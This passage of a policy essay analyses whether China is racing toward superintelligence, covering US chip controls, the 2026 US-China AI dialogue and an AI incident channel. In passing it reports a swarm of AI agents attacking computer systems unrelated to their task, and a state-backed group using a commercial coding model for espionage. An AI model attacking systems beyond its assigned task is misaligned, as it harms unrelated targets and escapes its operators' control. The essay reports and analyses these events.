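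Bauschard's question is harder for Amodei to answer. Cooperation on safety is meant to reassure China that the United States does not want to harm it, while the controls are meant to keep China behind. A frightened Chinese government might accept both if it believed that the United States would never use its lead to coerce China. Amodei's plan gives China little reason to believe this, and official talk of dominance makes it harder to believe. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, so Chinese officials may discount his view of which chips China should have.

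### Chinese plans and spending

Chinese government plans give some support to the claim that China is not sprinting to superintelligence. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focused largely on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. But a country short of advanced chips would probably concentrate on using AI widely even if it wanted to be first to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies also openly state more ambitious goals than the government's. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

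The spending figures have the same weakness, because China's smaller sums could reflect either modest aims or difficulty buying enough chips. In early 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. A month earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion American project, though Dodge and Hochberg report that investment has lagged well behind the announcement.

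Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models is equally ambiguous. It seems to be evidence against a race, because a state that expected AI to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best work. But Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way to damage the American companies that charge for their models.

### Chip controls as a test

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China then limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. If pressure produced compliance, China should have become more accommodating.

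The sharpest exchange came in the autumn of 2025, when the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Within two weeks, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. At the end of October, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. This looks like tit-for-tat, which even a greedy state has reason to play. Both governments may also have concluded that firmness works, since each could say its own retaliation had made the other back down.

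The controls lack the promise that Schelling thought a threat needs, because the United States has not named anything China could do about AI that would end them. That makes sense if their purpose is to weaken China whatever it does, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend. Both think the controls could preserve the American advantage for five to ten years, though they describe a good deal of smuggling and remote use of restricted chips. But China cannot learn from such controls that restraint will be rewarded.

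Many Chinese commentators expect US export controls to fail even at slowing China down. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The controls have probably strengthened that effort, but China had already set targets in 2015 for making its own chips, well before the controls began.

Loosening the controls was a more revealing test. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier rules. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which may have made it harder for a frightened China to see the move as friendly. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

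That December Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. According to press reports in early 2026, Chinese authorities first held up purchases and then approved some. The delay is some of the best evidence that China was not sprinting to superintelligence, because a government that was would probably have bought every H200 it could get. Chinese companies could not yet make anything as good in large numbers.

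Either fear or greed could lead China to avoid relying on American chips. A frightened government would not want to depend on chips that its rival could cut off, and a greedy but patient one would want to protect its own chipmakers for a longer contest. The chip sales to China are also weak evidence of American aims. Rendall and colleagues take them as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced, but Nvidia's profits are enough to explain them.

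### The dialogue since May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to official talks on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither side's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology.

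An agreement to hold talks is weak evidence of good intentions, because greedy states also have reasons to talk. CSIS's analysis of the summit, *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), interprets Xi's call for "strategic stability" as an attempt to prolong the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and buy time. American motives were mixed as well. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports former American officials as saying that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this would have a reason to disclose as little as possible in the talks.

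Some Chinese reactions fit the deterrence model. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. But these commentators write partly for a patriotic audience and may not reflect what Xi's advisers think. China also did not obviously make larger demands about AI as a result.

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls were not part of the talks. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish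 AI dialogue* (2026).

The news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that it must develop under human control. Either type of state could easily make Xi's remark, which also flatters China by comparison. But if Trump means what he says, he may see less of a common danger than Xi does, and a safety dialogue cannot do much to restrain a leader who thinks there is little to fear.

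In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So far the channel lacks the precise rules and yearly reviews that helped the Incidents at Sea Agreement last.

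### Why AI is hard to read

Governments misread each other's battleships even though they knew that navies owned them. AI is harder to interpret because private companies build most of the advanced systems. When Alibaba's chief executive talks about superintelligence, an American official has to guess whether he is speaking for Beijing, trying to attract investors or saying what he believes. A Chinese official has the same trouble with Amodei, who announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. If the American government had ordered the delay, it would have been some evidence of American restraint. Since it did not, the delay is mainly evidence about one company, whose American competitors may carry on.

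The same AI can also serve civilian and military purposes. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could find. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding product to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into a handful of them. The group could use a commercial American product instead of building its own weapon. The episode is further evidence that China spies, but it doesn't help much in judging whether China is racing.

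Capability is also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Rendall and colleagues stress that tests of AI are imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China, and each government's estimate of the gap has a random error with a standard deviation of six months. Each then has a 31 per cent chance of being wrong about who is ahead. If their errors are independent, there is about a 21 per cent chance that both governments think they are behind, and the same chance that both think they are ahead. In the first case, both may speed up out of fear. In the second, both may be too confident in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips.

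Dodge and Hochberg agree with Rendall and colleagues that AI cannot be counted like missiles. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that arms control is therefore hopeless and the United States should go faster, while Rendall and colleagues argue that racing becomes more dangerous because nobody will know when the balance is shifting. Both could be right, which would leave the United States and China in a dangerous race with few ways to verify an agreement to stop it.

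### Proposals for reassurance

Several proposals would let one government show the other that it means no harm, or at least make a misunderstanding less dangerous.

| Proposal | What it could reveal | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Whether each side admits embarrassing accidents | A report may expose weaknesses, or disguise an attack as an accident |
| Sharing research on controlling AI | That the sender wants the rival's systems to be safe, but little about its other aims | Some methods may also make the rival's systems more useful |
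| Outside evaluators in companies | Whether companies keep to their stated limits, if the rival can question the evaluators | Foreign access could leak secrets |
| Slowing down alone | Willingness to give up part of a lead | The rival may catch up |
| Selling more chips | Little, since profit explains it | The buyer can use them for military work, and the seller cannot take them back |
| An inspected limit on the largest training runs | A good deal, especially if the side that is ahead accepts it | Hidden computing, and better methods that need less of it |

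The incident channel is useful because AI agents can now attack targets that nobody chose. In September Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Suppose that agents running on American servers broke into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. The United States then told them it was an accident. If it would say this 95 per cent of the time after a real accident and half the time after a deliberate attack, the officials should lower their estimate only to 55 per cent. If it also handed over detailed records, and would do both 95 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, they should lower it to 20 per cent. The channel will therefore be much more valuable if the two governments agree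 beforehand on what evidence comes with an alert.

Such details are easier to settle between people who already know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be talking regularly before an emergency arises. Some of these talks have taken place unofficially. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) discuss a seven-year series of private meetings on AI and national security, and the two sides' shared concerns about AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

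Rendall and colleagues favour sharing research on how to keep AI under control. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that no state wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has an interest in spreading any solution it finds. They also think that sharing would signal cooperative intentions. But a greedy state would have just as much interest in spreading a solution, which makes sharing weaker evidence of those intentions. Sharing may still be worthwhile because it reduces the danger of losing control.

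General promises are even weaker. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao calls this a valuable precedent and suggests that the two countries next define the sensitive areas where they cannot cooperate, and stop expanding them. If the United States kept to such a list, China would have some reason to believe that the chip controls were not the start of a wider attempt to hold back its economy. If the United States broke the commitment, the list would do more harm than having no list, as the vague rules of the Basic Principles did in the 1970s.

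A limit on AI training, verified by inspections, would require each government to open its most valuable computing centres to the other. This is why it would reveal the most and why it is the hardest to get. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods will probably let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware in the long run, so a limit on computing might only delay it.

### Observations that would favour each model

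The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that China is not sprinting toward superintelligence, but it is consistent with a China motivated by fear, ambition, or both. Some future events would be better evidence of China's motives.

| If this happens | A mainly frightened China | A mainly ambitious China | A China that is both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States announces a national superintelligence programme | Starts a programme of its own soon afterwards | Changes little, because it was already going as fast as it thought useful | Speeds up a programme it already had |
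| The United States slows down in a way China can verify | Slows down or opens some of its own work to view | Speeds up, or demands concessions elsewhere | Slows down only if the United States could quickly resume |
| Chinese chips and models catch up | Still supports inspected limits | Loses interest in them | Supports rules against losing control, but not limits on military uses |
| A Chinese system causes serious damage abroad | Sends a prompt warning with evidence | Denies responsibility unless it sees an advantage in admitting it | Warns about the accident but hides anything with military value |

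The first column of outcomes would support the spiral model and the second the deterrence model. The last column would favour a policy that treats AI accidents separately from Taiwan and military competition. No single row would be decisive. For example, a frightened government might hide an accident out of shame, and an ambitious one might start a superintelligence programme after an American announcement simply because it had heard that superintelligence was possible.

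The third row is probably the best test, because if China still supported limits after catching up, Dodge and Hochberg could no longer explain that support by its being behind. But Americans would learn the result only after losing their lead, which protects them if China turns out to be ambitious. Chinese officials can apply the same test to the United States today, while it is ahead. So far the American government has agreed to talks and a warning channel, and has let Nvidia sell some chips in exchange for a share of the revenue, but a government trying to win could have done all of these things too.
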